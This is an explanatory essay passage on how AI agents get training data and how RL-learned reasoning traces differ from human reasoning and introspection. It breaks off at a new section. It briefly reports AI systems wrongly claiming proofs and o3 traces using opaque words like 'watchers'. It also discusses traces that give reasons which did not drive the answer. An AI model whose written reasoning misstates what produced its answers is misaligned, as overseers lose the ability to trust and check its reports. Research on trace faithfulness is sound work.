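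The largest collection of this kind now belongs to a company, Standard Intelligence. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes its 11 million hours of screen recordings, more than 150 times as much video as Baker's team used. The company trained its model, FDM-1, on part of this set after labelling it with an inverse dynamics model. FDM-1 can explore complex websites and carry out sequences of steps in design software.

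But a published video is often a finished work too. Baker's team searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Someone making a video for beginners has good reason to cut the ten minutes they spent lost in a cave, and a labeller can't recover actions from footage that was cut.

### Paying people to record their work

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 computer tasks that recruited participants recorded themselves doing on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The tasks average 18.6 steps. Earlier projects had asked for flawless demonstrations, but AgentNet includes recordings with mistakes because Wang and colleagues thought that requiring flawless ones limited a model's ability to notice and recover from errors.

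To turn the recordings into training data, a program merged the recorded input, which could include thousands of tiny mouse movements for a single task, into clicks, drags and typed text. It also paired each click with a screenshot. Just before a click, the pointer is already over the right button, so a screenshot from that moment would reveal where to click. Wang and colleagues therefore used a frame from before the mouse began to move.

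Models learned little from the recordings alone. After training on about 27,000 of them, including some that the team has not released, a model completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop work. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for each step. Claude compared the screens before and after the action and, if the step was a mistake, explained why. The model being trained could learn from the reasoning that followed a mistaken step without learning to imitate the mistake. A model trained on a similar number of recordings completed 18.5% of the tasks when its training also included this reasoning, more screenshots of earlier steps and a broader mix of other data.

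The best result, 45.0%, came from a much larger model with more data, on a corrected version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on that version at the time. The improvement from 4.4% to 18.5% is a fairer measure of what the new training method added, though it doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the other changes. Claude wrote the reasoning afterwards, already knowing what each person had clicked, so it isn't a record of what people thought.

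Researchers are still collecting demonstrations in 2026. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes the shortage of good human recordings in specialised software as a bottleneck, and adds about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional programs. The recordings total roughly 55 hours of continuous video, or about 20 seconds per task, so they can't show much of how someone organises an afternoon's work. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reuses AgentNet's older recordings, together with others, to train a model that judges whether an agent has completed its task.

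### Having an agent follow the tutorial

Xu and colleagues turned tutorials into trajectories by having an agent follow them. A model rewrote each tutorial as a goal and a list of steps, GPT-4o tried to carry out the task on the real website, and a program recorded every screen and action. GPT-4o then judged whether the attempt had worked, with 84% accuracy. Xu and colleagues got 10,398 successful trajectories from 23,430 tutorials. Each attempt cost about 22 cents, and each success cost about 55 cents because many attempts failed.

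In a test with 400 tasks, the agent succeeded on 52% with a tutorial and 16% with only the goal. Part of the benefit came from the web address in the tutorial, which took the agent straight to the right page. So a description that doesn't record any clicks can still be very useful to a model that already has some skill at clicking.

Human recordings still seem to be more useful per example. A model choosing the next action on unfamiliar kinds of website got 42.1% of steps right after training on 10,000 of the new trajectories, and 47.7% after training on about 1,000 human ones, though the human recordings had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test. Training on both gave 52.6%, so the model learned partly different things from the two kinds of data.

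*TongUI* extends the idea to videos as well as articles and produced the GUI-Net-1M dataset. But people mostly write tutorials for tasks that many others want to do, so an accounts department's odd way of closing the books each month is unlikely to have a tutorial.

### A million trajectories, most of them short

In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is incompatible formats, not a shortage of data. They converted 13 collections into a common format of alternating actions and observations. Without a common format, every agent program needs a separate converter for each collection. They estimate that connecting the 13 collections to 100 agent programs would take about 489,000 lines of code without the shared format and 12,592 with it.

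The combined dataset has about 1.3 million trajectories. These are some of the collections in it:

| Collection | Trajectories | Average turns | How its makers produced it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Orca AgentInstruct | 1,046,100 | 1.3 | Models wrote it |
| Synatra | 99,900 | 1.0 | Models converted tutorials |
| Nebius | 13,400 | 16.2 | Agents worked on software |
| SWE-smith | 5,000 | 26.8 | Agents fixed artificial bugs |
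| Mind2Web | 1,000 | 9.7 | People used real websites |

Song and colleagues give an average length of 10.1 turns, but this counts every collection equally. Weighting each collection by its size gives about 1.8, so most of the "trajectories" are closer to a single question and answer than to the clerk's ten steps. Human demonstrations on websites make up less than a thousandth of the total, and they contain no written thoughts. This makes it easier to reconcile Song's team with *CUA-Suite*, because there is plenty of agent data but very little of it shows people at work.

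Training several models on the pooled data still raised their scores by about 20 points on average. The team used only samples from the largest collections. A small Qwen model's score rose from 4.5% to 21.0% on WebArena, a test that uses copies of websites. Training on the mixture usually worked better than training on one kind of task, but sometimes only slightly. On a test of fixing software, a larger model scored 40.3% with the mixture and 40.2% with SWE-smith alone.

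### Practice with automatic checks

Agents can also produce trajectories without a tutorial or a human example, if they have somewhere to practise and a way to tell when they have succeeded. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys dozens of such projects. Some let the agent act first and then write a task to fit what it did, which avoids impossible tasks.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses this approach:

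1. An agent explores a software environment, and a program records how its actions change things.
2. A model writes a request that those changes would satisfy.
3. An agent carries out the request with a guide based on the exploration.
4. A program checks that the agent produced the intended result.
5. The training example keeps the actions and leaves out the guide.

This produced 13,824 accepted demonstrations. The last step is like deleting the hint in STaR. The agent in the record goes straight to the right place because an earlier run had already explored, so a model trained on the record may learn to act as though it already knows where things are.

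*OS-Wizard* (2026) collected 10,919 trajectories, averaging about five steps each, by exploring 13 programs. *AgentOmnia* (2026) generates tasks, environments and checks together, and simulates users who behave differently or don't say exactly what they want.

Real software gives reliable results but takes money and engineering work to set up. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) compares this with having a language model simulate the software, which is cheap but can produce results that real software never would. As a compromise, the paper starts from a real, finished code project and has a model invent the actions that led to it, so the actions may be wrong but they end at a program that exists.

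Checking an agent's work now costs far less than having the agent do it. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a set of test websites that researchers can run on their own machines, coding agents cost between $166 and $689 to attempt 300 tasks, while judging their work cost less than $4. The same sites could be used for training, with the judge supplying the reward. Even at the lowest price, a million practice attempts would cost over half a million dollars, though a developer running its own model would pay less.

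### Naming the right button and pressing another

An agent may still fail to act on what it knows. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which each button pays out a random amount around its own hidden average. The player has 50 turns to earn as much as possible. In one example with five buttons, red has paid 0.5, three others have paid less, and the player hasn't tried yellow. Yellow might be better, though it is tempting to press red again.

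A standard method called UCB handles this by giving each button a score, which is its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations picked out the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.)

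When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it played almost as well as UCB. It seems to have been good at choosing among familiar options and bad at trying new ones, so the problem wasn't simply a mismatch between what it said and what it preferred. The smallest Gemma model instead tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record of the game, even if that button gave low rewards. Schmied and colleagues suspect this habit comes from pretraining, since other models trained by imitation do the same.

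Reinforcement learning made the small models explore more, but they still explored too little. Imitation worked better here. After training on 32,000 games played by UCB, the smallest model did about as well as UCB, whether or not the examples included written reasoning. At least in this game, the model could learn to act well from actions alone.

The game is artificial and the models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But they show that a model that gives a correct explanation won't necessarily act on it.

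### Experience in place of human data

In 2025, the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI would soon learn mainly from its own interaction with the world. They thought AI was running out of new things to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and coding. An agent's own experience keeps growing, improves as the agent does, and can lead to discoveries that no person has made.

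One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million of its own.

Baker and colleagues' results show why such a start can matter. Collecting a log in Minecraft takes 60 attack actions in a row. If an untrained agent attacks half the time at random, its chance of doing this in a given stretch of 60 actions is

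$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 10^{-18}.$$

Reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from when successes are so rare. When Baker's team trained an agent from scratch to make a diamond pickaxe, it never learned to collect logs reliably. Imitation alone wasn't enough either. The model that had learned only from videos made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. But an agent that was trained further to imitate videos about the early game, and then trained by reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute games, made the pickaxe in 2.5% of games. People given the same goal made it in 12%, though the agent found diamonds slightly more often than they did.

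Demonstrations aren't always necessary. AlphaZero was able to learn chess and Go without studying human games because even random play can end with a winner. Danijar Hafner and colleagues later trained an agent, DreamerV3, to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data, although it used a simplified set of actions.

The need for demonstrations therefore depends largely on how often a beginner succeeds by luck. If the chance of success is $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Xu's agent without a tutorial needed about six, few enough for reinforcement learning to begin, but someone pressing Minecraft keys at random would need far too many. Modern language models also succeed often enough to start learning this way on many office tasks, but only because they have already learned so much from human text.

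Developers still seem to find demonstrations useful. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) is about learning from experience at scale, but it first trains its agent on demonstrations from a wide range of software so that the agent can recognise controls and predict what they do. Silver and Sutton are probably right that most training data for agents will come from the agents themselves, but agents may still need people's data at the start, or when nobody can write a reliable check for success.

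### Meta records its staff

In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks as demonstrations for training its models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Meta also said it would not use the data for anything else.

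Staff started a petition, which had more than 1,500 signatures by early June. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to an internal memo that the BBC saw and Toohey summarises. In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought the company was unlikely to grant every request.

*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta was pausing the programme because it had let the whole company see sensitive data. *Facebook employee data exposed in Meta's own surveillance program* (Bellamy, 2026) reported that the data included private conversations and information about employees' performance, and put the number of signatures at 1,600. By 15 September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) was describing the programme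 as suspended.

It is unclear how much harm the exposure did. Meta said it had no evidence so far that anyone had deliberately exploited it, according to Ferra.ru's *Meta приостановила слежку за сотрудниками* (2026), a Russian summary of Washenko's story. This claim and the promise to use the data only for training both come from Meta. Even if both are true, the exposure shows that a company can intend to use recordings for one purpose and still fail to keep them private.

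### Consent and the work nobody records

Wang and colleagues had all their participants sign consent forms and took several steps to protect their privacy. But a recording of office work also captures people who signed nothing, such as a colleague whose message pops up or a customer whose address is on an invoice, and the participant can't consent for them. People who post screen videos have at least chosen to make them public, though many did so before anyone used such videos to train agents.

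Consent also affects what the recordings contain. Employees who can pause the recording will probably do so before they look up a medical appointment or write to the union. Others may work more carefully than usual because they know someone might watch. Similar selection and performance shape published text.

Automatically generated data doesn't fill this gap. *Activity Frames* (2026) points out that synthetic trajectories exist only for tasks an agent can complete, so they include too little of the work people do behind a login with private information. This work includes payroll, patient records and much of banking, where employers also have strong reasons to forbid recording. A developer could build an imitation payroll system for agents to practise on, but the agents would learn how its designers think a payroll office works.

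## How reasoning learned by reinforcement differs from human reasoning on the page

An agent that practises in real software leaves a record of its actions, and a model that practises on maths problems leaves a reasoning trace, the long working text it writes before it answers. Nobody edits this text before the model learns from it, and in the purest version of this training, nobody shows the model what a trace should look like.

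DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning alone to teach reasoning to a model called R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The researchers skipped the usual next step, fine-tuning on worked solutions, because they thought human solutions often leave out reflection and checking and so could hold a model back. Each problem came with an instruction to reason before answering, but no advice on how to reason.

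### One score for the whole attempt

A program scored the model's answers. In maths, it gave 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 if not, and for code it ran tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check.

The learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the model's attempts at a problem with one another. If the model writes $G$ attempts that earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

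$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

Training then makes the text of the two successes more likely and the text of the six failures less likely. To keep the model stable, the method limits how much the model gains from changing any attempt's probability in one update, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

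A success counts for more when it is rare. A single success in eight attempts would get +2.65, while seven successes would get only +0.38 each. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

The method gives every step in an attempt the same mark. A successful attempt might start with a wrong idea, continue with "wait, that can't be right", and end with a better idea, and all three parts get +1.73. Someone writing up the solution would have deleted the first two. Over many problems, the wrong idea should appear more often in failures and the habit of catching it more often in successes, so training makes the wrong idea rarer on balance and the habit more common. A model can therefore learn to backtrack without human examples.

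### Longer traces and a higher limit

Before this training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME maths competition. DeepSeek's preprint of January 2025 gave R1-Zero's final score as 71.0%, or 86.7% when it took the most common of many answers. The version published in *Nature* later that year gives 77.9%, according to Nature Asia, as does DeepSeek's revised preprint. The difference is only about two problems out of 30. R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500, another maths test, and on competitive programming are the same in both preprints.

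The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The original preprint calls this "an intrinsic development" rather than the result of outside adjustments, and nobody rewarded length directly. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length after about 8,200 training steps, and both accuracy and length then jumped. So the model learned to write longer traces within a limit that people set.

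DeepSeek also reports that the model began to re-examine its earlier steps and try other approaches. In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it stops and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." In the part of the trace that DeepSeek printed, it then squares both sides of the equation, as it had at the start. The phrase is better evidence that the model had learned to return to earlier steps than that it had found a new idea.

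### Readable examples for R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the model it intended for users, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and first fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable traces. It made these by sampling R1-Zero's reasoning and keeping the correct, legible attempts. Annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

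The original preprint says this step was meant to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. The revised one says the motive was "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking. R1 sounds that way partly because annotators gave its examples that style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's own design choices.

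| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| V3-Base after readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After more fine-tuning on mixed data | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Training on the examples alone produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at competition maths. DeepSeek attributes the lower maths score to the small number of examples. Later stages closed the gap on the AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad, where R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the finished R1 scored 78.8%.

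### Where the habits come from

V3-Base's pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning. DeepSeek says the data included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that V3-Base sometimes reconsidered its own steps before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training may therefore have made an existing behavior more common.

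In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues looked for such habits in two small models of similar size, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. They gave both the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown, and Qwen improved far more. Before training, Qwen already used four habits more often than Llama: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. For example, working backwards from a target of 43 might start with 43 = 45 − 2, which makes 45 a subgoal.

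A little fine-tuning on examples of these habits let Llama improve about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples reached wrong answers, so Llama must have been learning the habits rather than the solutions. Further pretraining on mathematical web text, selected to contain more of the habits, had a similar effect. Finished text therefore contains them, though apparently too rarely for Llama to learn them from its ordinary pretraining. The experiment used one game that suits this kind of search, and the researchers expect other tasks to favour different habits.

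In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions.

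For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves each of eight 60% of the time and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 256 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning has made the model much more reliable and slightly narrower. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, by contrast, could give a model reasoning patterns it didn't have before.

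Some of the base models' late successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. Yue's team read some of the rare successes and found that most included sound reasoning, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Selecting from what a model can already do may not be very different from learning something new. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 2% of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in $10^{17}$ attempts. If training raises each step to 60%, the model will succeed about once in 165 attempts. Training can therefore make a solution findable in practice even when the base model could already produce each step some of the time.

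Later work supports this view under certain conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what a model had seen in pretraining. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the base model could not solve in 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if the problems follow a curriculum. This fits the advantage formula, under which a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

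### People thinking aloud and people against the clock

Good human problem-solvers also have the four habits, but their reasoning can still differ from a model's in other ways. In 2025 Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues compared a very large collection of model traces with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. They labelled each for elements of reasoning such as breaking a problem into parts, choosing a way to represent it, and monitoring progress. People used more abstraction and thought more about concepts. Models more often listed possibilities or worked through a problem in order, even on open-ended problems where a more flexible approach was associated with success.

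Fifty-four recordings is a small sample, and thinking aloud leaves out some of a person's reasoning, as it does with writing. A person who sees at once that two problems have the same structure might say so in five words, while a model writes out every case. The labels for the two texts would differ, but part of the difference could come from what people leave unsaid.

Andrea de Varda and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring effort instead of content. In 2025 they found, across seven kinds of reasoning task, that people took longer to answer the problems on which a model wrote longer traces. This held both between kinds of task and between easier and harder problems of the same kind.

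The result suggests that traces respond to difficulty in a human-like way, although nobody had trained the model to match people's response times. It doesn't show that people and models take the same steps. Two different methods can both take longer on harder problems, so the time one takes could predict the other's quite well even if their steps differ.

### Mixed languages and words like "watchers"

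Traces also contain things few people would publish, such as repetition, changes of language partway through, ordinary words used in strange ways, and occasional passages that are impossible to follow. R1-Zero's reward depended only on the answer and the format, so it didn't penalize any of this.

The advantage formula shows what happens to a habit that has no effect on the answer. Take the same eight attempts, two of them correct, and suppose that four contain some Chinese, one of these correct and three wrong. Their advantages add up to

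$$\sqrt{3} - 3 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} = 0,$$

so training pushes neither towards Chinese nor away from it. But if both correct attempts happen to contain Chinese, along with two wrong ones, the sum is about +2.3 and the habit grows. Over many groups such accidents should mostly cancel, but until they do, a useless habit can spread.

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the language mixing to V3-Base's pretraining text, which was mostly Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the traces more consistent but slightly lowered performance, perhaps because the model could express some ideas more easily in the other language, or just because it was now trained toward two goals.

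Repetition has several likely causes. A phrase that has already appeared twice is likely to appear again, so language models tend to loop even without reinforcement learning. Extra tokens can also give a model more computation, as with the rows of dots that helped some small transformers. And if training doesn't penalize length, checking a sum for the fourth time can prevent a rare mistake without lowering the reward.

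The odd vocabulary is harder to explain. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning traces in which OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "watchers" in ways that made little sense in ordinary English. These words might have acquired a special meaning for the model, as abbreviations do in a person's notes. Or they might be accidents, like the Chinese text, that spread because they happened to appear in successful attempts.

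In 2025, Arun Jose tested whether the illegible passages in reasoning models' traces help them answer correctly. When the models had to answer using only the legible parts, their accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seemed to help. But when a model answered the same question many times, its more legible attempts were no less accurate. Perhaps models can use illegible passages without needing them, or perhaps deleting them damaged the surrounding text. The Claude models in the study produced readable traces, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make traces illegible.

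This is less foreign to human thought than it looks. A mathematician's scrap paper may mix two languages, repeat a failed calculation and use symbols that nobody else understands. Scrap paper would be a fairer comparison for a raw trace than a published proof, but very little of it is available.

### A 125-page search and its proof

The best public example of a search paired with its finished proof concerns a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs.

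OpenAI's human-edited paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, reprints the model's original answer. OpenAI also published 125 pages of reasoning as *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*.

The model's answer has the virtues and faults of a finished proof. After a few lines of notation and standard facts, it builds a number system from some chosen prime numbers, with no explanation of why anyone would try this. The editors later explained that Erdős's grid consists of the numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1, and that the new proof replaces these with richer number systems of increasing size.

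The reasoning starts from the grid and tries to beat it. In one early attempt, the model takes $d$ arrows of length one and marks every point it can reach by adding some of them together. Three arrows give eight points and 12 unit distances, like a flattened drawing of a cube. In general this gives

$$n = 2^d \text{ points and } \tfrac{1}{2}\,n \log_2 n \text{ unit distances},$$

which falls behind the grid as $n$ grows. The model comes back to this construction at least twice more in the first ten pages and rejects it each time for the same reason.

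On page 8, a calculation with larger number systems seems to show that a fixed share of all pairs could be one unit apart. The model writes, "That cannot be right", because mathematicians had already proved an upper bound of about $n^{4/3}$ such pairs, and it looks for a loss that the calculation missed. On the next page, it describes the main ingredients of the eventual proof: an endless series of number systems whose complexity stays under control while a fixed prime keeps splitting into more factors. But it writes that the gain might be small and that it knows of no ready-made theorem, then moves on to other ideas.

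By page 117, the model has a version of the proof. It then switches from a kind of series based on the number 2 to one based on 3 to avoid some complications. Its final answer mentions this only in a parenthesis. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) found it unclear why the model chose 3, so they looked for a clue in its reasoning. Their own version of the proof uses 2 and is a little simpler.

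Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians in that collection, noticed that most of the reasoning tries to disprove the conjecture, although most experts believed it. He says the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, then worked methodically. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself and considered number systems of increasing size, but found the idea "very scary" because such calculations take a long time and often fail. Another deterrent, according to Will Sawin, is that the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives exactly the same bound whichever number system one chooses, so mathematicians have no encouragement to try a whole series of them.

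A person and a model had a similar idea, but the model kept working on it. Thomas Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and wide technical knowledge. Gowers saw no obvious sign that it searched less efficiently than people do, but acknowledged that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step it wrote.

This pair is weaker evidence about what traces look like. OpenAI calls the document a rewritten summary, so its fluent English and phrases like "I was tempted by" may come from the rewriting, which could also have removed any illegible passages. The document also records a success. OpenAI had tried its models on a collection of Erdős problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result doesn't show the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. The published reasoning has been edited and selected for an audience, much like the texts that models learn from.

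### What a correct answer doesn't require

Reinforcement learning preserves checking, backtracking and trying another approach because they lead to more correct answers. It can also make a model more persistent than people would tolerate, since a model doesn't have to justify to a department the time it spends on an unlikely idea. The same training can make a model persist when it shouldn't. DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes reasoned for too long about simple questions.

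Human reasoning also has features that serve other people, and checking the final answer doesn't preserve them. One is readability, which DeepSeek had to restore with rewritten examples and a separate reward. Another is giving credit. Wood notes that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. If a person had written it, readers would assume the author didn't know that work and had reached the ideas independently. A model has in some sense read all of it, and its proof would be just as correct without references.

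## Whether a written account of thinking is a record of it

A model's reasoning trace or a person's explanation of a choice could be wrong, even though it looks like a record of how the answer or choice was reached. Reading the account won't show whether it is accurate, but researchers can change something that affects the outcome and see whether that factor appears in the account. Psychologists tested people this way decades before anyone tried it on language models.

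### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so no difference in quality can have decided the choice. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

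Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than consulting a memory of their thinking. In another of their studies, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed most of what the readers reported about themselves.

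Human text contains many plausible reasons for choices, so a model trained on it could probably write a convincing reason for almost any answer, including one it reached in some other way.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper might correctly remember thinking that the last pair felt smoother without knowing that its position had prompted the thought.

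In "choice blindness" experiments, people pick the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes then presents the other face as their choice. Many explain why they prefer the face they rejected. *People confabulate with high confidence* links these invented explanations to decisions that had weak support. People choosing between identical stockings also have very little to report.

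People seem to describe how they chose more accurately when the options really differ. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options that varied in several ways, as rental homes do. They then compared each person's account of how they had chosen with the method that best explained their choices. Accuracy varied a lot across the five studies, but people were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

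### Speaking thoughts and explaining them

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks and when. People can say what they are attending to while they attend to it. If the question comes later, or concerns something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the experimenter asked participants why they had accepted more electric shock than average, which nobody could answer from memory because it requires a comparison with strangers.

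The two sides also read a 1931 experiment differently. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint.

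Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who did not remember the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even the reports that mentioned it, because people who had first seen a different, useless hint all credited the useless one instead.

Ericsson and Simon recommend having people think aloud, which is how Flower and Hayes studied writers. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), they suggest warming up with a multiplication problem such as 24 × 36. Someone working it out might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These fragments come from 4 × 36 = 144 and 20 × 36 = 720, but a listener who didn't know long multiplication would struggle to follow them.

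Explaining the same sum to somebody changes the task. The speaker has to spell out each step, correct anything unclear, and perhaps switch to a more orderly method that is easier to describe. This often improves performance, so an explanation may contain better thinking than usual, which makes it a poor record of how the speaker would have done the sum without having to explain it. Worked solutions for students are explanations of this kind.

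In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining their thoughts improved it. Both tended to slow people down. This supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction, but there are exceptions. In one experiment, thinking aloud changed people's accuracy at simple addition and their choices between two gambles. Even when scores are equal, a spoken report may be incomplete, and the same thoughts might not have occurred in silence.

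### Moments without words

Much of people's experience may not be verbal. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, use a beeper that sounds at random moments during the day. Participants note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer goes over the notes with them within 24 hours.

In a study of 30 students with about ten moments each, they were speaking silently to themselves in 26% of the moments. Individual rates ranged from 0% to 75%, and five students had no inner speech at all. Small samples probably don't explain all five. If everyone had the same 26% rate, the chance of finding none in ten moments would be

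$$0.74^{10} \approx 0.05,$$

which would give only one or two such students out of 30.

The other moments contained mental images, feelings, attention to sensations, and what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, which is thought without words, images or other symbols. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019) say in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* that each occurs in roughly a quarter or more of sampled moments, sometimes together. But when they gave 260 other students a questionnaire, the average estimate for inner speech was 68%.

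The beeper may not be more accurate than the questionnaire. The interviewers train people to question their first descriptions, such as "I was saying to myself", which could lead some to discount real inner speech. Random beeps also tend to catch people driving or straightening their hair, and someone working through a proof may think in words more. Even so, a complete transcript of a person's inner speech would probably leave out much of their thinking.

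### Needed, faithful and readable

A model's written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. People often confuse the claim that the reasoning is faithful with the claims that the model needs it to reach the answer and that people can read it, but each claim has to be tested separately.

| Claim | A way to test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the trace | Delete or change part of it and see whether the answer changes | The model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything |
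| The trace is faithful | Change something that affects the answer and see whether the trace reflects it | The trace gives a reason that made no difference |
| People can read the trace | Ask people to follow it | The trace uses words in senses that only the model uses |

A trace can pass one test and fail the others. The rows of dots that helped some small transformers were needed, but a reader could learn nothing from them. A tidy solution that a model writes after settling on its answer may be readable without being needed or faithful.

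### A professor's hint

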